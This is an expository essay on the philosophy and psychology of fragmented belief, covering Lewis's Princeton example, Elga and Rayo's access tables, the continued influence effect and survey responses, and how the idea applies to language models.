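# How prompts, cues and framing engage different parts of one system's beliefs

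## Beliefs that are held but not always in use

In philosophy and psychology, believing something means taking it to be true and being disposed to act and reason accordingly. A person has many beliefs but uses only a few at a time. Which ones they use may depend on where they are or how someone words a question.

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described three beliefs he once held about Princeton, New Jersey. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, but the third allowed at most 20, so the three could not all be true.

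Lewis used the example in an argument about logic. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a person who drew every consequence of contradictory beliefs would believe everything, which Lewis plainly did not. Some logicians wanted to avoid this result by weakening the rules of inference. Lewis preferred to keep the rules and suppose that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments. In one fragment, the street ran east-west and the railway was parallel to it. In another, the railway ran north-south and the street was parallel to it. He never reasoned from both fragments at once, so he believed each of the three things without believing all three together. Once he did consider them together, he came to think that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast-southwest.

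Lewis preferred to say that, before the correction, he believed whatever at least one fragment contained. He also allowed a stricter standard, on which a person believes only what every fragment contains. By that standard, he believed only one of the three things, that the street and the railway were parallel.

Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how a man with inconsistent beliefs about direction might behave. When asked on Nassau Street which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. When asked on the train, he points along the track. To get from the street to the track or back, he always walks at right angles to both. Since the street and track are parallel, his two answers differ by 90 degrees, and someone who met him only on the train would never learn of the answer he gives on the street.

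Lewis followed one sensible picture of Princeton in one place and a different one in another. It might seem simpler to credit him with a single, contradictory set of beliefs, but Egan argues that this gets his behaviour wrong, because a man who always thought the town had an impossible geometry might choose directions at random or give up. Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer; Egan, following Seth Yalcin, suggests an atlas. An account of this kind must also explain which page a person uses when. Access tables, which pair each circumstance with the information available in it, are one proposal for doing so.

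### Standing beliefs and beliefs in use

Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs from standing beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought seldom crosses his mind. When it does, his belief is occurrent. The rest of the time it is a standing belief, which he still holds, just as a runner who can do a six-minute mile still has that ability when asleep. Some standing beliefs are easier to recall than others, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, different prompts trigger their recall differently.

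The comparison with the runner fits a dispositional account of belief. On this account, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to agree when someone mentions the rain, to show surprise if the pavement is dry, to draw the obvious conclusions and to take the rain into account when making plans. Critics have raised two difficulties. First, no behaviour follows from one belief alone, since a person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also think umbrellas work and want to stay dry. Second, people hide what they think. A Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges were wrong in 1937 had good reason never to show it. Most philosophers who still favour dispositions have therefore added private ones, such as silent disapproval, and they now mention other beliefs and desires when describing the dispositions that make up a belief.

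Many others, probably most, think of a belief as something stored in the mind, which the believer retrieves when needed. On either account, a person can hold a belief without using it. A belief can be defined well enough for both accounts as a lasting disposition to treat something as true in reasoning and action.

A belief can be in use without being in mind. Lewis could walk from the street to the railway without thinking about compass points, and his belief that the two were parallel would still guide him. People can also fail to use a belief they hold. Egan tells of a friend who was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power failed. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to switch on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house, and would have said so if asked, but for half a minute reasoned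 without those beliefs.

Why this happens depends on how the mind organises its beliefs. On one model, beliefs form a single connected web, in which a change to any belief can spread to all the others. On the rival model, fragmentation, they sit in separate compartments, perhaps with several copies of the same belief, and a change in one compartment may not reach the others. Lewis's story fits fragmentation better, but an anecdote cannot decide between the models, and a defender of the web could reply that changes take time to spread through it.

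### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words "The cat sat on the", an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026), the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be parts of words.) To write an answer, the program selects one of the likelier words, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

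The model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the developers adjust in training, hold what it has learned. In pre-training, the first of two main phases, the model learns to predict how existing texts continue. In post-training, the developers adjust it further so that in conversation it gives the kind of response that people or other models rate highly. The weights then stay fixed while the model is in use. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that the model applies the same weights once for every token, so a text of eleven tokens takes eleven passes through them. Unlike the weights, the internal activity that each pass produces is temporary.

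A model's only other source of information is its context window, the text it works from when it produces the next word. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of up to a million tokens for the current flagship Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Much of the text in the window does not come from the user. A company that offers a model to the public usually puts a system prompt before the conversation, with standing instructions about the model's role and manner, and the product may add notes that the model wrote in earlier conversations. So when two people type the same question into different products, the model receives different text in each case.

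An instance is the model as it runs in one conversation. A popular model has many instances running at once, all with the same weights but each with its own context window. If a user mentions a preference on Tuesday, a new instance on Thursday has that information only if its context window includes a note about it.

Chance also affects which answer a model gives. The model normally picks each word at random, favoring the likelier ones, and a setting called temperature controls how far it strays from the likeliest. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. If a model answers yes to a question 70 percent of the time and no otherwise, asking it twice in the same words will produce two different answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

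A persona is a recognisable character, with fairly coherent views and traits, that a model adopts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a model to write as a wide range of characters, because predicting how a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum continues requires some grasp of the person speaking. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. They are unsure how complete this account is. But a prompt can certainly change a model's behaviour radically, and one way to describe this is as a change of character.

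An experimenter can put two versions of a question to two fresh instances of a model, and neither conversation affects the other. A psychologist can't do this with one person. Lucille, a character in another of Egan's examples, has already heard the first question when she answers the second. If the two instances answer differently, the cause must be the text in the context window or chance, since the weights are the same. A belief may still have changed, however. If a user tells the model something new, the instance may rely on it ten messages later, and Beckmann and Butlin note that on some accounts of belief this counts as forming one.

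### In what sense a model believes

All this assumes that a language model can have beliefs. The easiest defence of the word is Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if ascribing them captures a pattern in its behaviour that is hard to see otherwise. When a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on food, the belief that a hurricane may be coming connects these actions. Dennett accepted that by this standard a sophisticated enough chess computer would have beliefs too.

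In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take up the practical half of the idea and leave aside what belief is. They ask whether an observer can infer a degree of belief from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others, and they find that this works for highly capable models. In one of their illustrations of how it could fail, a model gives an event a 60 percent probability and then refuses a bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. A one-dollar stake would win two dollars, so at 60 percent the bet gains 80 cents on average, and a model that refuses it is not acting on the probability it gave. Smolin and Wilder found such mismatches much less common in the most capable models.

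Some philosophers reject even this modest usage, or accept it only with conditions. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "believes" and "knows" tempt people to see these systems as more human than they are. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks that views like Dennett's ascribe mental states too freely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that there is no strong evidence that the models have the intentionality people ascribe to them, meaning mental states that are genuinely about something. Marks and colleagues find it fraught to ascribe beliefs to the model itself but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

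As a compromise, David Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs" in his Simons Foundation talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, leaving open whether they are real beliefs. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, would then quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and that one must eventually decide between quasi-belief and belief. That may be right for the question of whether models have minds, but predicting what a model will say or do doesn't require that decision, and "belief" can serve as a working description.

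A doubt that is harder to set aside is whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally, but they judge the evidence about the models' dispositions inconclusive. If a model's answers changed haphazardly with every rewording, an observer could not predict them, and the word "belief" would not be useful even as a description. Lewis's answers about north also changed, but in an orderly way, and anyone who knew where he was standing could have predicted them.

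Activation here means that the setting in which a person or a language model has to answer or act engages some of its beliefs and leaves others idle, with no belief gained or lost. (Engineers use "activations" differently, for the temporary numbers inside a network.) The beliefs in use on a given occasion make up a belief subset. A small change in the question can change the subset, as in Egan's example of Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. Asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. Asked whether the child's name was "Gretl", she nods and says of course it was. Both questions call for the same information, and anyone can put the same pair to a language model in two fresh conversations.

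Someone who heard only Lucille's first reply would conclude that she had no idea, while someone who heard only the second would conclude that she had known all along. But the second question included the name, and people also say yes to be agreeable or because they are guessing. A system's stated view is what it says it thinks on a particular occasion, and Lucille has given two. What does either show about what she believed before anyone asked?

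## Access tables, a model of what each question can reach

Lucille cannot recall the name Gretl but recognises it at once, so it is hard to describe her by listing what she believes. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, suggest listing what information she can get at in each situation instead. Their first example is the reverse phone book, which sorts entries by number rather than name. Computer hackers prized it in the early 1980s, before online number searches. A hacker who wanted to trick the person at 545-3899 could find the name in seconds, ring, and use it to gain that person's confidence. With an ordinary phone book, he would have had to read through hundreds of pages. Both books contain the same information, but each makes it accessible, meaning immediately available, for a different purpose.

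Human memory can be lopsided in the same way. Jack seldom sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in flat 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he says he knows it but can't come up with it. He could take a letter to the right flat using only the name on the envelope, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

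Many people have to think for a while to name an English word that ends in "mt", although they have known the word "dreamt" and its spelling for years. If someone had first told them that "dreamt" is such a word, they might well have thought that they already knew that. On Elga and Rayo's account, solving the puzzle makes old information accessible for a new purpose. Some philosophers would say that the solver also learns something new. Elga and Rayo doubt this, and if they are right, the solver has the same beliefs before and after.

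An elicitation condition is a situation in which a person has to answer or choose, such as hearing a name and having to supply the flat number. An access table lists these conditions and the information available to the person in each. The two relevant rows of Jack's table are shown below.

| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a name and asks for the flat | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
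| Someone gives a flat and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

Anyone who also knows what Jack wants can use the table to predict what he will do, by assuming that he acts sensibly on the information in the row he is in, which may be false. A cyclist typically starts a right turn by steering left, but most cyclists would say they start by steering right, so a cyclist's table has a true entry for riding and a false one for explaining. An entry also doesn't imply that the person has a sentence stored in their head, because they may produce the information when they need it. Similarly, a customer who cares only about speed doesn't care whether a bookseller prints each copy to order or keeps a full warehouse, if both ship equally promptly.

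### Degrees of belief

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, replace these all-or-nothing entries with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. Standard decision theory gives a person a single credence function, which assigns a credence to every proposition and obeys the laws of probability. Elga and Rayo give each row its own credence function. Under their Fragmented Choice Rule, a person in a given condition should use the credences in that condition's row to choose the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability). If the person's table has only one row, the rule is the same as in the standard theory.

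Suppose a ticket costs 0.60 and pays 1 if some English word ends in "mt", and the buyer cares only about the money. Her expected gain from buying is her credence that such a word exists, minus 0.60. In the first condition, she has just written "dreamt" in a letter and her credence is 0.95, so her expected gain is 0.35 and she buys. In the second condition, nothing has brought the word to mind and her credence is 0.10, so her expected loss is 0.50 and she declines. The ticket, its price and her knowledge of English are the same in both conditions.

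Each choice is rational given the credences behind it. Robert Stalnaker, whose work Elga and Rayo build on, had already remarked that all of a person's actions can be rational in this way even if no single picture of the world guides them all. But someone can still make her lose money by combining the choices. In the second condition she would gladly sell a ticket of the same kind for 0.20, since she expects to pay out only 0.10 on it. A trader who buys one then and sells it back to her for 0.60 after she has written her letter makes 0.40 whether or not there is such a word.

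Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, points to a different fault that the rule misses. Someone who has promised to collect the children from school, but keeps working on a paper without thinking of the promise, may well be maximising expected utility according to their row of the table. They should have thought of the promise, but the rule covers only how they use the information that comes to mind.

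People can also change their tables by thinking. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, John Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated logical sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but at first he gives it a fair chance. As he works through it, he updates every row of his table with each logical fact he notices, until all the rows give the sentence probability 0 and he declines the bet. Egan thinks it is too demanding to require that each insight reach every row, since updating the row Watson is using would be enough to explain his decision. Either way, Watson's reasoning is closer to belief change than to activation, because it alters what the rows contain, whereas the ticket buyer only moves from one row to another.

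### Why plain belief is not enough

Elga and Rayo give an example in which Jack can fill the gap in "The person in flat … is Beatrice Ogden" but not in "The person in flat 23-H is …". Both gaps complete the same sentence, so if believing that sentence were enough to fill them, he would manage both or neither. Modelling Jack therefore takes a table that records what he can reach from each question.

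One reply is that beliefs come and go, so Jack has no belief about 23-H until someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, and then he quickly forms one. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack beforehand makes the answer come so easily. If nothing does, his memories were no part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. If a memory does, a full description of Jack has to specify which memories he can recall in which conditions, and that description is effectively an access table. Another reply is that the two questions concern different objects of belief. Jack believes that "23-H" correctly fills the first gap but has no belief about how to fill the second, although the same fact settles both. Elga and Rayo accept that this works, but they count it as another way of tying information to conditions, because each belief now includes the question it answers.

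They seem right about both replies, and a description of Jack has to mention conditions somewhere. But it doesn't follow that he has several bodies of belief. A critic who thinks he has one body of belief and patchy recall can accept every step of the argument.

Conditions matter even more when the answers conflict. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups and just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. She never hesitates, so she isn't uncertain. She could be described as believing both that the man had a beard and that he did not, but that description also fits a second witness who picks beardless men and has the artist draw bearded ones. To tell the two witnesses apart, one has to pair each answer with the condition that brings it out.

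Lewis was willing to say that such a person believes whatever at least one of their fragments contains. Elga and Rayo reject that standard because someone stuck on the "mt" puzzle would then be confident both that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling and that it is not. They also reject the stricter standard of counting only what every row contains, since she would then lack confidence in a spelling she has known for years. They prefer a looser test, in keeping with the dispositional account of belief, on which a person can fairly be said to believe something when their table predicts enough of the behaviour that usually goes with believing it. By this test Jack probably believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, but in other cases there may be no clear answer.

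Aronowitz (2023), in a review of *The Fragmented Mind*, raises a doubt that affects Lucille more than Jack. Lucille's two questions require different information, because someone who knew only that the child's name began with an A could answer the one that contains "Gretl". An access table doesn't distinguish a question that conveys information from a condition that merely puts someone in a different frame of mind, such as spinning in a circle. Lucille's table would therefore include her "yes" without showing whether the question had drawn on a belief she already held or given her a new one. Jack's two questions are better matched, since each supplies one half of the pair and asks for the other.

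### How finely to divide the conditions

A theorist using an access table has to decide how many conditions to distinguish. A table with a single row cannot capture the difference between Jack's two answers. If every occasion gets its own row, with one for his sister's question on Tuesday and another for the same question on Wednesday, the table will fit anything he does and predict nothing. Elga and Rayo therefore require conditions fine enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. There is no formula for balancing these requirements.

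Jack's second row does fairly well on both. It covers a question at a party, a parcel for 23-H that needs a name on it, and a visit to the door, and it would be wrong if he managed any of these easily.

The conditions in an access table have to distinguish kinds of behaviour as well as times and places. Egan borrows from Stalnaker the case of a chess player, here called Ron, who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Ron does both in the same room at the same time, so time and place cannot separate the two behaviours. Elga and Rayo cite a real case, a patient known as D.F., who could not report the angle of a slot but could post a card through it without error.

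How to limit the number of rows in a table is still an open question. Egan warns that some pairing of situations with information will always match what a person does, and that a match is even easier to find if the person's values can also vary between rows. A theorist could require the rows to correspond to real divisions in the mind. Elga and Rayo instead judge a table as an interpretation of behaviour, by how much behaviour it covers and how systematically it does so. They leave open whether each person has one correct table or whether theorists should use whichever table is most fruitful.

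### Stalnaker's belief states and Yalcin's questions

Elga and Rayo took their idea of divided belief from Lewis and Stalnaker. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains that Stalnaker treated a belief state as a set of possible worlds, roughly the ways things might be that the person has not ruled out. On this account, a person believes something if it is true in every world in the set. This implies that people believe far more than they do. They would believe everything that follows from any of their beliefs, because it is true in all the same worlds. And since the truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, anyone who believed one of them would believe them all.

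Stalnaker's remedy was to allow a person several belief states at once, each expressed in its own kind of situation. The person may never draw a conclusion that needs premises from different states. He pointed out that the states can all be stable and present all along, so the person need not be switching or wavering between them. Likewise, the ticket buyer has both rows of her table all the time, and the letter only determines which one she uses.

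On Seth Yalcin's model, belief is relative to a question, which divides the possibilities into rival answers. "Who lives in 23-H?" puts all the possibilities in which Beatrice Ogden lives there in one group, all those in which some other particular person does in another, and so on. Mandelkern's handout *Mind & Language* (2026) gives the formal version, on which a person believes something relative to a question if it is true throughout every answer their beliefs leave open. A person may have no belief state at all on some questions. Jack could then have an answer to "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" and none to "Who lives in 23-H?", since these divide the possibilities differently. The model seems less useful when the question stays the same and something else brings out a different answer, as the letter does for the ticket buyer. An access table can include such a difference because its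 conditions need not be questions.

### Whether a divided mind is a defect

Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that some minds would do better with several conflicting bodies of belief than with one consistent body, even if they had unlimited processing power, because their ways of forming beliefs are liable to go wrong. Egan thinks this is true of some human ways of forming beliefs, possibly including perception.

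Suppose a walker can't help believing, for a moment, that any long dark shape on the path is a snake. The belief does little harm if it governs only where she puts her feet, but if it spread to everything else she thinks, she might conclude that the local wildlife survey was mistaken and start warning her neighbours. Egan describes keeping such a belief separate as damage control, because it stops an unreliable belief from distorting others through inference and from guiding too much behaviour. Egan also considers beliefs that are well argued but impossible to live by. Someone convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing causes anything can argue accordingly there and still play billiards as before.

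The argument holds only if the mind can't avoid forming some beliefs unreliably, since forming the right beliefs in the first place would be better still. A division that keeps errors from spreading can also keep corrections out. Egan mentions that people who learn that some evidence was bad may keep some of the conclusions they drew from it. Division therefore helps only if it separates doubtful beliefs from sound ones.

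### Norby's objection

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, agrees that people often fail to use what they believe but denies that talk of fragments helps to explain it. If beliefs are stored memories, whether a person retrieves one depends on things like how recently they last retrieved it, how often they have rehearsed it, and whether there is a cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". These factors vary between memories, even within a single memory system. A picture of an octopus may bring back what a person knows about octopuses but not what they know about spiders, although the same system handles both. Fragments would therefore have to cut across the divisions that psychologists recognise, and Norby concludes that they are not psychologically real.

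A defender could reply that "fragment" is just a useful term for beliefs that come into use in the same circumstances. Norby thinks this makes the theory trivial. The theory implies that people act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active, but a fragment being active just means that people act on the beliefs in it. So the theory implies only that people who are disposed to act on a belief are disposed to act on it. Psychologists could specify the actual conditions, such as cues and recency, but then those conditions would explain the behavior and the fragments would add nothing to the explanation.

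Claiming only that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances doesn't help either, because they also sometimes act on things they don't believe. Someone who hears that "the man with the gold tooth" stole a hat may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, while knowing that the tooth isn't gold.

Elga and Rayo avoid the first charge by making no claim about mental divisions. In ordinary decision theory, giving someone a credence of 1/3 in rain tomorrow doesn't imply that they have a sentence about rain in their head with "1/3" attached. Likewise, a row in an access table doesn't imply a separate division of the mind. This lets Elga and Rayo compare very different minds. Two aliens of different species could have the same information available in the same condition even if nothing inside their heads was alike. By the same reasoning, an experimenter could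 draw up an access table for a language model without knowing how its network stores what it has learned.

The charge of triviality seems weaker against tables than against fragments, though neutrality does not answer it. Norby's law is empty because nothing identifies the active fragment except the behaviour it is meant to explain. A row in a table has a condition, such as a question or a task, that an observer can identify in advance, so the row can turn out to be wrong. Because the row contains information rather than a list of actions, it also yields predictions about actions that nobody has yet observed. Norby could say that such rows are just the empirical generalisations that make fragments unnecessary. That may be true, but the table would still be useful without the word "fragment".

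The gold tooth is a harder case, because the polite listener's table would have a row in which the tooth is gold, and nothing in the table would mark that row as politeness. Elga and Rayo's test for belief helps a little, since someone who talks as if the tooth were gold in a single conversation lacks most of the dispositions that go with believing it. But some real beliefs also show up only in narrow circumstances, and the test has trouble distinguishing them from polite agreement.

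Other theorists treat fragments as real parts of the mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, as Aronowitz describes their view, hold that new environments open new fragments, so a person who studies a chart of pastries in a Portuguese class may store it separately from everything else they know about pastries. The number of fragments someone has is then a matter of fact, so theorists can't add more at will, but experiments could show that fragments don't exist. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes a dilemma in which fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

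### What a table leaves unexplained

An access table shows that Jack can get from the name to the flat but not back, but it doesn't explain why. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, argues that such cases call for a model of how people store and retrieve information, and regards fragments as a crude simplification. A poor chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves already knows every fact that makes it possible. Such players can typically combine two or three facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and existing models of fragmentation don't account for that.

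The rows can also contain too much. Suppose formula A entails B and B entails C, and a student sees each step but not that A entails C. A row that reflects both steps gives A no more credence than B, and B no more than C. It therefore gives A no more credence than C, so it already reflects the connection the student has missed. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* takes this objection from Bjerring and Tang. Elga and Rayo could put the two steps in different rows, since they require a row to reflect only the obvious connections between sentences the person is attending to. Using separate rows is plausible for a long proof, but less so for three short formulas on the same page.

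The article attributes such failures to how a mind processes its beliefs. It describes a machine that transforms one formula step by step until it matches another or time runs out. This machine can find both short connections but miss the long one, although nothing in it is divided. On this explanation, Lewis had a single set of beliefs about Princeton but had not yet combined them. A divided mind and a slow one could give the same answers in every condition, in which case they would have the same access table.

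## Evidence that people draw on different beliefs in different settings

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that experiments on memory support fragmentation over a single web of belief. They state each view as a set of five claims.

| | Web of belief | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | All beliefs sit in one store | Beliefs sit in separate fragments, each of which a person can reach independently |
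| Revision | Depends on the person's whole stock of beliefs | Normally happens inside one fragment at a time |
| Contradictions | When one belief changes, all the others adjust to stay consistent with it | A contradiction prompts repair only if both beliefs are in the same fragment |
| Copies | One copy of each belief | Several fragments may hold copies of the same belief |
| Resistance to change | Greatest for beliefs whose loss would force the most other changes | Greatest for beliefs with the most copies |

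The unified and fragmented views of belief differ most clearly in what they predict when irrelevant details change. If all of a person's beliefs guide every answer, then moving to another room, or waiting three weeks without learning anything relevant, should not change what they say. If beliefs are divided into fragments, a change of room or date can bring a different fragment into use, and the person can give a different answer to the same question.

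The web and fragmentation views also disagree about which beliefs are hardest to change. On the web view, these should be the truths of logic and arithmetic, since giving one up would force many other changes. On the fragmentation view, they should be beliefs that come up in every setting, such as the belief that one is a decent and intelligent person. Most people would take a mathematician's word that 2 + 2 need not equal 4 in some exotic algebra, but few would accept a panel's finding that they are stupid. This fits the fragmentation view, but people would have a motive for thinking well of themselves even if that belief were not repeated across fragments.

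Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't claim that any philosopher has endorsed all five parts of the web. A defender of the web could keep the single store by dropping the claim about contradictions, or by treating contradictions as lapses, like slips in arithmetic. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also see no important difference between two stores that a person can use only one at a time and a single store when only half of it is within reach, and they admit they have no idea what evidence could distinguish the two. So even if every experiment supported them, Norby could still hold that people have one memory and patchy recall. Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, thinks separate storage explains only a small part of people's failures to act on their beliefs.

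Bendaña and Mandelbaum partly answer Norby's charge of triviality. They suggest that fragments have headings, as files do, and that the heading is usually the place where the person learned the information. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café should recall it faster after a reminder of the café. If no heading fits, the search moves to another feature the person has noticed, then to the fragment they used most recently, and finally to the largest one. They offer these rules as speculation, but an experimenter could use them to predict what a person will recall.

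### Old associations and retracted causes

The effect of place is clearest in conditioning. A dog in room A learns that a bell means food. In room B, the experimenter rings the bell without food until the dog stops salivating, a procedure called extinction. Back in room A, the dog salivates at the bell again without further training. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that researchers have found this return, called renewal, in almost every kind of conditioning where they have looked for it, in people as well as animals, and after as many as 160 extinction trials. The response can also return with time alone.

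Extinction evidently doesn't erase what the animal learned first, so the animal must retain something from each room. But the two lessons need not conflict, since the bell can mean food in room A and nothing in room B. A dog that has learned both has good reason to respond differently in the two rooms, because the room, unlike an incidental cue, is evidence about whether food is coming. This explanation works less well for responses that recover with time. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also leave open whether the dog acquires a belief or a bare association.

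The best-known evidence that people store both a claim and its denial comes from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994). Participants read thirteen short messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth, the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Participants read a correction, either in the next message or at the end, saying that the room had contained neither. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, they answered questions about the fire.

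Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that 90 percent of those who saw the correction still referred to the paint or gas somewhere in their answers. Asked why the fire spread so quickly, one wrote "Oil fires are hard to put out." About half of their inferences, 4.9 out of 10, fitted the retracted story. Yet everyone who saw the late correction, and more than 90 percent of those who saw the early one, could recall it when asked. The early correction worked no better than the late one. Johnson and Seifert took this as evidence against the idea that people simply fail to find and revise conclusions they have already drawn, since readers who saw the early correction had less time to draw any.

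Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants believed both the original claim about the paint and its correction. In their view, participants drew on a fragment of belief that included the paint when asked about causes, and on a different fragment when asked about corrections. The same readers did rely on each in turn, but at least two other explanations fit this result.

One explanation is that readers build a single account of the fire and keep the paint in it because otherwise the account would lack a cause. In an earlier pair of experiments, Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, had 61 students read versions of the same reports. Those who read about paint and gas in the warehouse, with no correction, drew an average of 3.88 inferences that fitted the retracted story. Those who also read a correction drew 3.40, which was not a significant difference.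 Students who read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas drew only 1.13, although 80 percent of them could recall what the shop sold, so remembering the materials was not enough to produce the inferences. In the second experiment, with 81 students, a correction that came with evidence of arson reduced the number from 4.14 to 2.60, presumably because arson gave readers another cause for the fire.

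The wording of the question mattered too. Across all three groups in the first of these experiments, 64.5 percent of students referred directly to the materials at least once, but only 13.1 percent named them when asked outright what caused the fire. Some of these students had never seen a correction and had no reason to doubt the report of paint. A question about toxic fumes may just lead people to think of something that gives off fumes.

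The other explanation is that people remember the cans but not what the report said about them. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the fire experiment online and added a group who never read the original claim that there was paint in the closet. This group read only the correction, which said that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas had in fact been empty. When they answered in their own words, they blamed the paint and gas about as often as readers who had seen the original claim. They can hardly have been drawing on an old belief, since they had never read the claim. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the shop across the street, unless a closet at the scene of the fire suggests a cause even when it is empty.

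*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, September 2026) tested the idea of a single incomplete account more directly. The 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut because a company dumped chemicals in the water, then read that there was no evidence against the company. The sources were either journalists or less credible bloggers. Some participants learned the source before reading each claim, and others only afterwards. The researchers asked participants how they understood the story after the accusation and again after the retraction.

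Learning about the sources early affected participants' final judgements, and much of that effect came through how they understood the story after the retraction. Learning about them late, but still before the final judgements, made no difference. It should have if both claims were in memory and participants only had trouble retrieving the right one. Hey and colleagues conclude that people judge from one account that still contains the accusation, although some of their results didn't fit this explanation. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* sets out the rival view that the claim and its correction coexist in memory and compete when a person tries to recall what happened. That view is closer to fragmentation, and each explanation could be true of different people or stories.

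The basic effect is reliable, but its size varies a great deal. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study from 2026, reproduced it with new stories and found that it shrank when the correction came with a reminder of the original claim. When Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, presented the fire as a series of tweets, 27 percent of those who saw a plain correction recalled it but still used the retracted cause. In a second experiment the figure was 65 percent for the fire but only 22 percent for a story with the same structure about a van crash and a supposedly drunk driver, though each version had only about 20 readers. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested retracted claims about a person's behaviour, such as kicking a dog. The claim kept its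 influence in one of their three experiments, and participants discounted it completely in the other two. The 90 percent in the original experiment is near the top of the range.

### Answers that people put together when asked

People may form many of their survey answers only when asked. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) proposed that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues. Instead, they have considerations, meaning reasons for leaning one way or the other, and many of these conflict. When an interviewer asks a question, they average whichever considerations come to mind, which depends partly on recent events and earlier questions in the survey.

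Suppose someone has ten considerations about a welfare programme, six in favour and four against. Three come to mind at random, and the person goes with the majority of those three. The person would oppose the programme one time in three, and would give different answers in two interviews 44 percent of the time (2 × 1/3 × 2/3), even though the ten considerations stay the same. Now suppose an earlier question about taxes always brings one of the objections to mind, and two more considerations come at random from the other nine. The person would then oppose the programme 58 percent of the time.

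Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley described an extreme case in 1950. A survey asked Americans whether the United States should let in communist reporters. Just over a third said yes when that question came first, but nearly three-quarters said yes when they had just answered a question about letting American reporters into the Soviet Union. The earlier question presumably made people think of fairness, which is a good reason to let the reporters in.

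In Zaller and Feldman's model, such a person has a lasting set of considerations about the reporters, not two opposed beliefs, and the survey determines which considerations the person uses. This is still activation, but of reasons rather than beliefs. The model differs from an access table mainly in allowing for chance, so the same person can answer differently twice under the same conditions.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that this could not happen if people used everything they knew the first time, because a second guess would only add error.

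Some of the gain is arithmetic. If two guesses differ, the squared error of their average is always smaller than the mean of their squared errors, but not always smaller than the squared error of the first guess. If the true answer is 32 percent, guesses of 20 and 50 average 35, which is better than either because they miss on opposite sides. Guesses of 20 and 10 average 15, which is worse than 20. So if averaging improves on people's first guesses, their second guesses must often go wrong in a different way.

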